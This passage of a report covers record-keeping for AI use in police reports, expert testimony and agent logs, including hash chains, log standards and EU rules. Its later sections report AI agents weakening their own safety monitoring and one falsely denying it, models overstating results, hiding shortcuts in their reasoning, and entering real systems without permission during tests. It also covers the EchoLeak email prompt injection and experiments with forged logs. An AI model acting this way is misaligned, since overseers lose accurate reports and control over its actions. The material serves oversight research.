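Axon responded to the new law by adding a setting that retains original drafts. According to the guide, the setting was released in December 2025, just before California's deadline. It was off by default and remained so in the guide's May 2026 revision. Axon says departments should update their policies and retention schedules before turning it on. To comply, a California department that uses Draft One must therefore turn the setting on or save the drafts another way.

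Even then, a department can break the rule by choosing a setting that deletes each draft along with the associated footage. SB 524 requires the department to keep the draft as long as the report, which it may keep longer than the footage. If footage expires after three years and the report after ten, the draft would be missing for the last seven. Axon warns departments not to use the setting if they keep reports longer than footage. Drafts can also be lost in Axon Records, the company's records system, where redacting a narrative under a partial sealing order deletes the whole original draft. A department that needs the draft must download it first.

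Axon saves the original draft but none of the officer's edited versions, which satisfies the enacted text but would not have satisfied the early version of the bill. Software can still compare the original with the final report. In June 2025, Axon (2025) described using a language model to assess the changes between Draft One's text and the submitted report. So the company could study officers' edits while its customers had no draft to examine.

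Some departments complied by not allowing AI to write reports. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order dated 31 December, did not authorise any generative AI program for writing police reports. It states that the law requires a policy even from departments that don't use AI. The department later began to reconsider. In July it asked vendors for information about such programs and estimated that a contract would cost between $500,000 and $3 million, according to McWhinney's *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (2026). The request specified that officers must control the content and structure of their reports, but that requirement would not by itself create a record of what they changed. Fresno's police were already using Draft One when the law passed, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards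 when police use generative AI* (2025).

The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses police narratives written with AI assistance. The office therefore doesn't have to determine which sentences came from a model, as long as officers disclose that they used one.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police to publish whether they used safeguards such as minimum editing and deliberate errors, and whether officers could bypass them. The state Senate passed the bill 28–0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows no House vote before the Senate filed the bill away in March. Publishing these settings would help outsiders judge a department's overall practice, but would not help a defendant find out where a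 particular sentence came from.

### An expert who could not recall his prompt

Expert witnesses often have more freedom than police in how they use AI. They also have to explain their methods under cross-examination, and may be unable to if they kept no record.

*Matter of Weber*, which a New York court decided in October 2024, concerned a trustee who had held on to a property in the Bahamas. An expert witness for the other side estimated what the trust would have earned if she had sold the property and invested the money. He had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his figures, but in court he could not recall what he had asked it, identify its sources or explain how it reached its answer.

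The judge himself asked Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund from the end of 2004 to the end of January 2021, and got different answers on three court computers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and slightly more than $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but the judge thought that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, so that the court can hold a hearing on whether to admit it. He also found faults in the damages calculation that were unrelated to Copilot.

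This calculation has one right answer once the inputs are fixed. If *r*₁ to *r*₁₉₃ are the fund's returns in each of the 193 months, with dividends reinvested, the final value is

*V* = 250,000 × (1 + *r*₁)(1 + *r*₂) … (1 + *r*₁₉₃)

A spreadsheet of the monthly returns would have let anyone repeat the calculation, which is what NQA-1 requires of engineers. A saved prompt would have been less useful, because it would have shown whether the expert asked the right question and what answer he got, but not which returns Copilot used, if any. For a calculation like this, an expert should keep the prompt and do the arithmetic outside Copilot.

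### Methods, drafts and proposed Rule 707

In US federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must normally submit a report that gives the basis and reasons for each opinion, and the facts or data considered. The same rules protect drafts of that report, and most communications between the expert and the lawyers, from disclosure. A prompt can resemble a draft, as with "Make this paragraph clearer," or the basis for an opinion, as with "Estimate how far this chemical would spread in a flood." The other side has a good reason to see the second kind, because it is part of the expert's method.

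*Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* is an environmental group's lawsuit against the oil company. In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in the case treated an expert's prompts as part of the methodology and ordered the expert's side to produce them. The order was stayed in June.

The reasoning behind the order is strongest where the model did analytical work. An opponent can ask an expert why she chose one formula over another, but neither of them can ask the model, and another run may give a different answer. If she asked five times and reported only the most favourable answer, the report would omit the other four, just as a paper can omit failed experiments. The objection is that a long session mixes analysis with drafting. A model might suggest an assumption while rewriting a paragraph, so requiring disclosure of the whole conversation would also expose drafts that the federal rules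 protect. A judge could order production of only the exchanges that shaped the expert's opinion, but someone would have to sort them, and the expert's own side would usually do the first sort.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 covers machine output that a party offers without an expert to explain it. The output would have to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony, including sufficient data and a reliable method reliably applied to the case. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published it in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the normal timetable, it cannot take effect before December 2027, so federal courts do not yet apply it.

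The rule would not have governed *Weber*, a state case in which an expert testified. Its text also does not require anyone to save prompts, but it could encourage people to keep them, since a party will struggle to show that a method was reliable if nobody can establish what the method was.

### Who wrote the prompts, and for whom

Lawyers and their clients have stronger protection than experts who testify. *Attorney–client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. *Work-product protection* covers material that a party or its representative prepares for litigation. This legal term is unrelated to the "work product" that an auditor examines. An opponent with a substantial need can sometimes obtain facts from this material, but courts protect a lawyer's opinions and strategy much more strongly.

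Three federal rulings applied these protections to prompts, with different results:

| Case | Who wrote the prompts | On whose direction | Service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, August 2024 | The authors' lawyers | The lawyers' own | ChatGPT, which the opposing party runs | Protected, apart from the prompts behind results used in the complaint |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, 10 February 2026 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Her own | ChatGPT | Protected |
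| *United States v. Heppner*, oral ruling 10 February 2026, written opinion 17 February | A defendant who had lawyers | His own | Publicly available version of Claude | Not protected |

In *Tremblay*, authors sued OpenAI for using their books to train its models. Before filing, their lawyers tested what ChatGPT could tell them about the books, and they put some of the results in the complaint. OpenAI asked for the rest, including any tests that had failed to support the claim. A magistrate judge ordered the lawyers to hand them over, but the district judge overruled that part of the order. She reasoned that the choice of questions revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case. The lawyers still had to hand over the prompts and account settings behind the results they had used.

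That division is a sensible way to protect lawyers' thinking, but it limits what a reader can infer from the complaint. If the lawyers tried 50 prompts and five gave striking answers, OpenAI would see only those five. Luo and colleagues found the same selection problem in AI-written papers. It matters less in a complaint, because a complaint contains allegations rather than evidence and OpenAI could answer it by running its own tests.

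In *Heppner*, a fraud prosecution, the defendant knew he was under investigation when he used Claude to prepare documents about his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. The judge rejected privilege because Claude is not a lawyer and the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it. He also had little basis for expecting confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect his prompts and disclose data to others, including government authorities. Work-product protection failed too, because his lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor directed him to prepare them. The judge left open whether a lawyer's instruction would have changed the analysis.

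The plaintiff in *Warner* also acted on her own initiative, but she was representing herself in an employment case, and the federal civil rule on work product expressly protects material that a party prepares. The magistrate judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person the plaintiff had disclosed her thoughts to. The terms of service also mattered less, because sharing a document with almost any outsider can destroy privilege, but work-product protection usually survives unless an opponent gets the document or becomes likely to.

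The *Warner* order came out a week before the written opinion in *Heppner*, so it was not a response to that opinion, and neither ruling binds other courts. The two are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because a self-represented litigant does the work that a lawyer would otherwise do, while it is less clear whether a client who consults a chatbot without telling the lawyer is doing that work. But it is odd that a person can lose protection by hiring a lawyer and then preparing for the case alone, and other judges may well take a broader view of what a represented client can protect.

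The kind of service is likely to matter most for privilege. A business account whose contract forbids the provider from training on prompts or disclosing them would support a better claim to confidentiality than the consumer terms in *Heppner*, but it would not make up for the lack of a lawyer's involvement. For the strongest claim to privilege, a client would want both a confidential service and a lawyer's written instruction to use it, and that instruction is worth keeping.

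### Whether disclosure discourages record-keeping

If opponents can obtain prompts, people may stop keeping them. Axon's explanation for discarding drafts is direct evidence of this, because the company designed its product to avoid disclosure. An older example comes from US civil cases, where opponents could often obtain an expert's draft reports before 2010. The committee that revised the federal rules heard that lawyers and experts had become guarded with each other and worked in ways meant to leave no record for opponents to obtain. Some lawyers hired two sets of experts, one to consult freely and another to testify. The committee responded by protecting drafts from disclosure.

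The argument is weaker once a dispute has begun. A party who reasonably expects litigation must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If the party doesn't, and the lost records can't be replaced, a federal judge may order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive the opponent of the records, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. Expecting a prompt to be privileged doesn't make it safe to delete, because a court may disagree, as one did in *Heppner*. Experts hired for a lawsuit usually start work after the duty to preserve has arisen, so they have little room to adopt a policy of deleting prompts.

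The incentive therefore matters most in ordinary work, before anyone expects a lawsuit. A company can set its AI tools to delete chats after a day, and a police department can leave draft retention switched off if no law requires it. The engineer or manager making that choice can easily see the risk that an opponent may one day quote an embarrassing prompt. The risk of being unable to explain a decision is less obvious, and people probably give it too little weight. The expert in *Weber* had no prompt that an opponent could use against him, but he also could not defend his cross-check.

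Rules about keeping records are best considered separately from rules about who may see them. California requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report, but doesn't let it count as the officer's statement. Courts could similarly require experts to preserve whole AI sessions but hand over only the exchanges that shaped their opinions. If the parties disagreed about which exchanges those were, a judge could read the session privately and decide.

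## Keeping logs complete, unaltered and available

A judge can rely on the log of an AI session only if it includes everything relevant, nobody has changed it, and it still exists when the dispute begins. Software can make most later changes detectable. Events that were never recorded are harder to notice, and companies may delete logs long before anyone needs them.

### The gap in OpenAI's audit log

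Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can get an audit log of administrative actions on their accounts, such as creating an access key, adding a user or changing a project. In November 2025 OpenAI split a large internal service into smaller ones, and one of the new services dropped its audit events because it lacked a setting needed to publish them.

No alert went off because a separate fault in the publishing system had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. It learned of the gap from customers in February 2026. Engineers opened an incident on 19 February and found the cause and deployed a fix in just over two hours.

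Recovering the missing events was much harder. The gap affected 18 types of event. OpenAI could work out from its other databases that someone had created a key or removed a user, but not who had done it, because it had stored the person's account and internet address nowhere else. If a customer had changed a setting several times, OpenAI could recover only the latest change. It suggested that customers investigating this period use their own identity and change records.

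OpenAI now watches for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also adding a record of who acted to its main databases, as a second source. These alerts work best for frequent events. If a company removes only two users a year, nobody will notice from the count that one removal is missing from the log.

People often find such faults before the software does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest.

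### How a hash chain exposes changes

To make later changes detectable, log-keepers often chain the hashes of successive entries:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

Real systems usually use a function called SHA-256, whose output is 64 characters long, but a much simpler one is enough to show how the chain works. Let H(*a*, *r*) be the remainder when 7*a* + *r* is divided by 997, and let *h*(0) be 0.

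Suppose that Nadia's agent logs three numbers while it checks her steel bracket: the force of 5,000 newtons, a first stress of 188 megapascals (rounded), which exceeds the limit of 150, and a final stress of 125. The hashes are

*h*(1) = remainder of 7 × 0 + 5,000 = 15

*h*(2) = remainder of 7 × 15 + 188 = 293

*h*(3) = remainder of 7 × 293 + 125 = 182

If someone later changes 188 to 148 to hide the failed result, the second hash should be 253 and the third 899. Neither matches the value in the log, so a checker can see that the trouble starts at entry 2. Other changes are harder to catch:

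| What happens to the log | Hashes the checker calculates | Do they match those in the log? | Does the last one match a copy stored elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15, 293, 182 | Yes | Yes |
| Someone changes 188 to 148 | 15, 253, 899 | No | No |
| Someone changes 188 to 148 and replaces the later hashes | 15, 253, 899 | Yes | No |
| Someone deletes the last entry | 15, 293 | Yes | No |
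| The software never logs the 188 | 15, 230 | Yes | Yes, because the copy is also 230 |

The third and fourth rows show why someone else should hold a copy of the last hash. Without that copy, anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a valid chain. With the toy function, a forger could also find other numbers that give 182, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

Zhou and Yu found a related weakness while preparing to seal the rules for their measurements. Nothing anchored the last entry in a chain, so someone could alter one byte of it and both their audits would still pass. They added a checkpoint, a Git tag to mark the end of the chain, and a test that corrupts that byte.

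The last row is a small example of the problem with OpenAI's audit log, which was missing events. A hash chain on that log would still have passed every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for sealing agents' logs, lists completeness as a property it is not meant to guarantee.

### Signatures, timestamps and transparency logs

A digital signature shows which key-holder approved a record. The signer computes it from the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An outsider who changed Nadia's log could recalculate the hashes but could not sign them. The key-holder could do both, so the choice of key-holder matters. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops internet standards, hosts a draft called AGTP-LOG in which the log's operator signs the entries instead of the agent. This prevents an agent from forging its own audit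 trail, but a dishonest operator still could.

A trusted timestamp prevents anyone from writing a log in March and passing it off as one from January. The operator sends a hash to an outside authority, which signs it together with the time. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing agent sessions, traces the linking of hashes for this purpose to 1991 work by Haber and Stornetta.

A *transparency log* publishes hashes in a list that anyone can inspect and the operator can only add to. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, lists the certificates that identify secure websites. These logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. The operator can prove that an entry is in a list of a million by supplying only about 20 hashes, since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9. A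 similar proof shows that today's list still contains all of yesterday's. Nadia's employer could publish the last hash of each session this way without revealing anything in the session.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if an organisation runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the organisation. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that controls what agents may do, acknowledges the same limit. The system reports the log's latest hash so that the operator can store a copy externally. If someone with full access rewrote the entire log, only that copy would expose the change.

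### A second record by a different writer

None of these methods can recover an event that nobody logged. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, recorded four. The fourth email may have bypassed the log, its entry may have gone missing, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

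Zhao proves a general version of this point. If the agent sent only approved emails in one month, and in another month also sent an unapproved one without logging it, its log would be the same for both months. No method that reads only this log can therefore correctly confirm the firm's claim. Finding a single unapproved email is enough to refute the claim, provided that the record of approvals is complete.

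The same example shows why approvals need an independent record. The agent's log for one email contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The log is evidence that the interface registered a confirmation under the user's account, but the firm's policy required permission from the server.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a second record helps. An agent's *harness*, the software that runs it and carries out its tool calls, normally writes its log. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it write a false log in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's check. The researchers also kept a ledger, outside the harness, of every message to and from the model and every program the agent ran.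 Comparing the ledger with the logs exposed all 28 falsehoods.

In a harder test, the researchers set the rules for comparison before the runs began and used a model from another company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. On 84 unaltered logs, the check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms. The ledger also matched, byte for byte, the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, which gives some protection against an operator who tampers with the ledger.

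Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues altered each of 115 logs in one place and asked people and AI models to judge whether each log had been changed. The human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The model that best distinguished the two flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals.

The ledger also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. An unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs. It had refused those calls and logged neither the calls nor the refusals, so the logs looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Their tests lasted at most seven minutes per task, so the method still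 needs testing on sessions that run for hours.

Many organisations already have a second system that records what an agent does, and only need to keep its records. A laboratory instrument may log each measurement, a code-hosting platform logs each push, and a model provider may store each call. Comparing these records with the agent's own log every week would catch gaps sooner than waiting for a customer to complain.

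### Draft standards for agent logs

Companies do not yet have a settled logging standard to follow. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and that a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. The IETF also hosts several proposals as Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless renewed.

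The most detailed is by Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*. Every record would contain the agent's identity and version, the session, the time, the action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. Some of its other rules address weaknesses described above:

- When a policy check blocks a decision, the software must log the refusal before the action could have run. An entry made afterwards would not prove that the check stopped anything.
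- The first record should state whether the agent writes its own log or a separate component does. For agents with stronger verified identities, a separate component should write it.
- The last record contains a hash for the whole session, which the operator should store in a separate append-only system.
- If a crash prevents the software from writing a record, it must add an entry about the gap when it resumes.

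The rule about gaps works only if the software detects that it has missed something, which OpenAI's monitoring did not do. The draft also gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, which the EU has since postponed, and wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes. Because of these errors, companies should not rely on the draft's compliance tables.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, describe how to audit work that passes between several agents. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's, and the user gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Each party would keep its own records with shared identifiers, so that an auditor could link them and find where the request changed. Their main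 design keeps the audit store separate from the agent, because an agent's record of itself cannot settle a dispute with a third party. They also allow each agent to run its own store, but acknowledge that this requires more trust in whoever operates the agent.

Both are individual proposals. An IETF working group has adopted a broader draft on agent identity, called AIMS, which requires audit records to be tamper-evident. But Zhao points out that the minimum fields AIMS requires do not include an action's details, such as the recipient of an email. An auditor with only those fields could confirm that the agent sent an email and had some permission to do so, but not that the permission covered that recipient.

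### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers (the companies that supply the systems) to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a deployer may have no logs to keep if its vendor holds them all.

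None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, set new dates:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, under Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
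| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that Annex III covers uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, among others. The annex leaves out most of the work people now do with AI. A general assistant that drafts a research paper, an expert's report or a code change would normally fall outside the logging duties, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The police uses in Annex III include assessing the reliability of evidence but not writing reports. An agent that drafts a stress calculation for a plant probably doesn't count as a safety component, because it never becomes part of the plant, even though an error in the calculation could endanger people.

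Even where the duties apply, they leave much unspecified. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not specify what to log about an agent's tool calls, changes to stored memory or delegation to other agents. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging only inputs, outputs and errors does not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confused roles or weak oversight.

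Six months can also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues worry about attacks that corrupt an agent gradually, which a company may not recognise until after it has deleted the early logs. Ordinary investigations can also start late. The police watchdog announced its investigation into the Maccabi ban more than nine months after the force sent its written briefing. The Act does not apply in England, but a force that kept logs only for the Act's six-month minimum could have deleted the relevant one by then, unless told to preserve it.

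### Privacy and the cost of keeping logs

The main argument against keeping logs for longer is privacy. Prompts often contain other people's personal data, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that replacing names with pseudonyms may not protect those people. The retention duties in the AI Act are subject to data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances.

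Erasing an entry from a hash chain would normally look like tampering. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating each hash from a digest of the content and the decision, not from the encrypted content, so the software can erase old content and the chain still verifies. In Sharif's format, a "tombstone" containing the original hash replaces the erased entry, so a checker can accept the break. Both methods let an auditor see that content has been erased. A tombstone also gives a reason, which the auditor has to take on trust.

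Sharif's draft goes further and bans raw prompts and outputs from the audit log, which would hold only their hashes. Operators who want to keep the text must store it elsewhere under tighter access. If they don't, an investigator can verify a copy of a prompt but can't read the prompt without one. Hashes also protect short pieces of data less well than Sharif suggests. Someone with the hash of a ten-digit phone number can try all ten billion possibilities in seconds on a good graphics card. Zhou and Yu kept a list of sensitive terms out of their hashed inventory for this reason.

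The cost of storage is a weaker reason to delete logs. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the ledger saved each version. If a firm ran 10,000 sessions a year and each log took 5 megabytes, the logs would fill 50 gigabytes and the ledger up to 139. Storing both would cost less than ten dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Redacting logs and answering requests for access to them would probably cost far more, because people have to do much of that work.

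A sensible policy would base how long a log is kept on the finished work. If a bracket's design relies on a calculation for 30 years, the log of the session that produced the calculation is worth keeping for as long, with personal details removed. The log of a session that only reworded an email can be deleted within weeks. California already ties retention to the finished work in its rule for the first drafts of police reports.

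### Whether an AI system's own account can be the record

Recent results suggest that keeping only an agent's summary of its work would be a mistake, even though the summary is shorter than the full log and usually contains less personal data.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results, so a reader who had only the write-ups would have overrated both methods.

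Asking the agent directly is no safer. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The denial would have misled an investigator whether the agent was hiding something or simply wrong.

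Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, but this text can leave out shortcuts the model took, even if it seems more candid than a report. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who counted only the mentions would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

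Written reasoning is still useful despite the accident. If a model writes that it is taking a shortcut, an auditor has a good reason to look for one. If it mentions no shortcut, that is much weaker evidence that it took none. Sharif's format has an optional field for a hash of the agent's reasoning, which could prove that nobody had edited the text later, but not that the agent had mentioned every shortcut it took.

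Reviewers may not keep track of which parts of a log are the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to examine logs and cite their evidence. Each model overestimated the share of its evidence that was based on more than the agent's own words, by between 18 and 55 percentage points. Software that labels each passage with its writer would help, especially because AI-written summaries of logs can leave out important decisions.

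An agent's account still belongs in the file, but as a claim for someone to check, like the assumption by Nadia's agent that the load was static.

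## Reconstructing incidents from logs and transcripts

An investigator has to check an agent's account of an incident against other records, and the suspected cause determines which records matter. A transcript may show that an agent ignored a warning, but the reason could be its training, its instructions or its tools.

### Causes and the records that reveal them

In aviation, investigators trace an accident back from a pilot's mistake to the conditions, supervision and airline practices behind it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt this approach to agents and look for three kinds of cause:

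- *System factors* are present before anyone gives the agent a task. They include its training data, the feedback it received, the training methods, its system prompt, and faults in its harness.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular job. Examples are an unclear request, a tool with more access than the task needs, and a web page with false information or malicious instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. The term describes visible faults in the agent's behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks as people do.

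One of their examples is a coding agent that adds card payments to a website. The agent may overlook existing code and plan a duplicate. It may misunderstand subscriptions and leave out the recurring charge. It may choose to build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists, or choose well but forget to handle errors.

Different records help to identify each kind of cause:

| Record | Causes it can reveal |
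|---|---|
| System prompt, harness logs, system documentation and change logs | System |
| User's prompts, outside information the agent read, details of its tools | Contextual |
| Written reasoning, responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers | All three |
| Exact model version and settings, with access to run the model | All three, mainly because investigators can recreate the incident |

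A transcript alone often shows what went wrong but not why. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Any user could see this in a conversation, but only OpenAI could look for the cause, because only OpenAI knew what it had changed. Even OpenAI could conclude only that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

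A log may also leave out what happened to a tool before the agent used it. For example, if an agent uses a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the agent or its user accepted a site's data policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it.

Ezell and colleagues would include only redacted logs in an incident report and have developers keep the full logs for investigators. Developers would keep logs for a standard period, and for longer if an incident needed investigation or the agent did riskier work, such as making purchases. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible.

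They tried their framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, using only public information. An email containing hidden instructions could lead Copilot to reveal a user's private data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public notices, they could identify a contextual factor (the malicious email) and a system factor (the harness's failure to filter it).

But the notices did not show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. An investigator would need Copilot's logs and written reasoning to tell which, and the change log for its defences to judge whether the fix was adequate.

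### What later papers add

In July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues proposed an incident report that people would complete in stages. Reporters first describe what the system did, without explaining why, and list suspected causes in a separate section. They mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. Follow-up reports have the same incident number, so readers can see how the account changed.

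They also ask organisations to record changes to safeguards, operating procedures and oversight. An agent's transcript would not normally show that a manager had relaxed a safeguard the week before. They leave some problems open, including how to decide when a single incident begins and ends.

Pustozerova and colleagues, who published in September, consider attacks on agents and draw on the views of 23 experts. They add several records to the list by Ezell and colleagues:

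- **Memory:** everything the agent reads from its stored memory or writes to it, because an attacker may have planted false information there earlier.
- **Delegation:** the person or agent that started the task, each agent that passed it on, and whose permissions applied to each action.
- **Messages between agents:** every agent may work as intended while their combined behaviour causes harm.
- **Autonomy:** how much freedom the design allowed and how much the agent had at the time. Someone who approved each change had a different role from someone who let the agent run unattended, even if they used the same software.

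They also warn that a detailed log may still be hard to interpret. An entry recording a click at a certain point on a page is much less useful than one recording that the agent clicked "approve". Nobody has yet worked out which of these records should be mandatory, or how much activity before and after an incident to keep.

### Anthropic's search for incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents and disclosed three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

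In each incident, Claude was taking a test in which it had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured, and Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that it relied on an AI agent for this search, and that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missed transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January, in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

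Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, although a complete transcript existed. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If Anthropic had kept the transcripts for only six months, the evidence could have been gone by August.

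The larger search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search with only an even chance of catching each incident would still catch all four one time in 16. The incidents were also similar, since all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. A different kind of incident might be harder to detect.

### Why the models did it

The transcripts showed what the models did and in what order, but it was harder to determine why. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. It retreated from this explanation in September, and now thinks it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

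Showing the evidence to other copies of the same model gave one reason for doubt. In its written reasoning during the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet for only about 1% of its actions. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

The researchers also reran parts of the incidents. They cut off a saved transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence in it, and ran the model from there many times. They then counted how often the model still took the action in question:

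| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More evidence that the systems were real | The share of runs in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45%. |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. |
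| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It kept interacting with the target in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | The share fell to about 23%, and most of these runs only read information. |
| Opus 4.7 | A forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | It stopped in every run. |

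Mythos 5 probably made poor decisions as well as misreading its surroundings. If misreading had been the only cause, stronger evidence should have made it act less often, but only an explicit statement did. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission.

Reruns can also correct an overly favourable impression from a single transcript. In the third incident, an unreleased research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

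Asking the models was less reliable because their answers depended on how they were questioned. Researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. It acknowledged that they might in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Opus 4.7 usually claimed to have permission, but when asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that it had none.

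The reruns do not perfectly match the original conditions because they use edited transcripts and simulated responses. Some also start after the model has already behaved badly, which may make it more likely to continue. The researchers relied heavily on AI models to classify the results and could not check every classification. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of that incident, but they would need access to the models to repeat the experiments.

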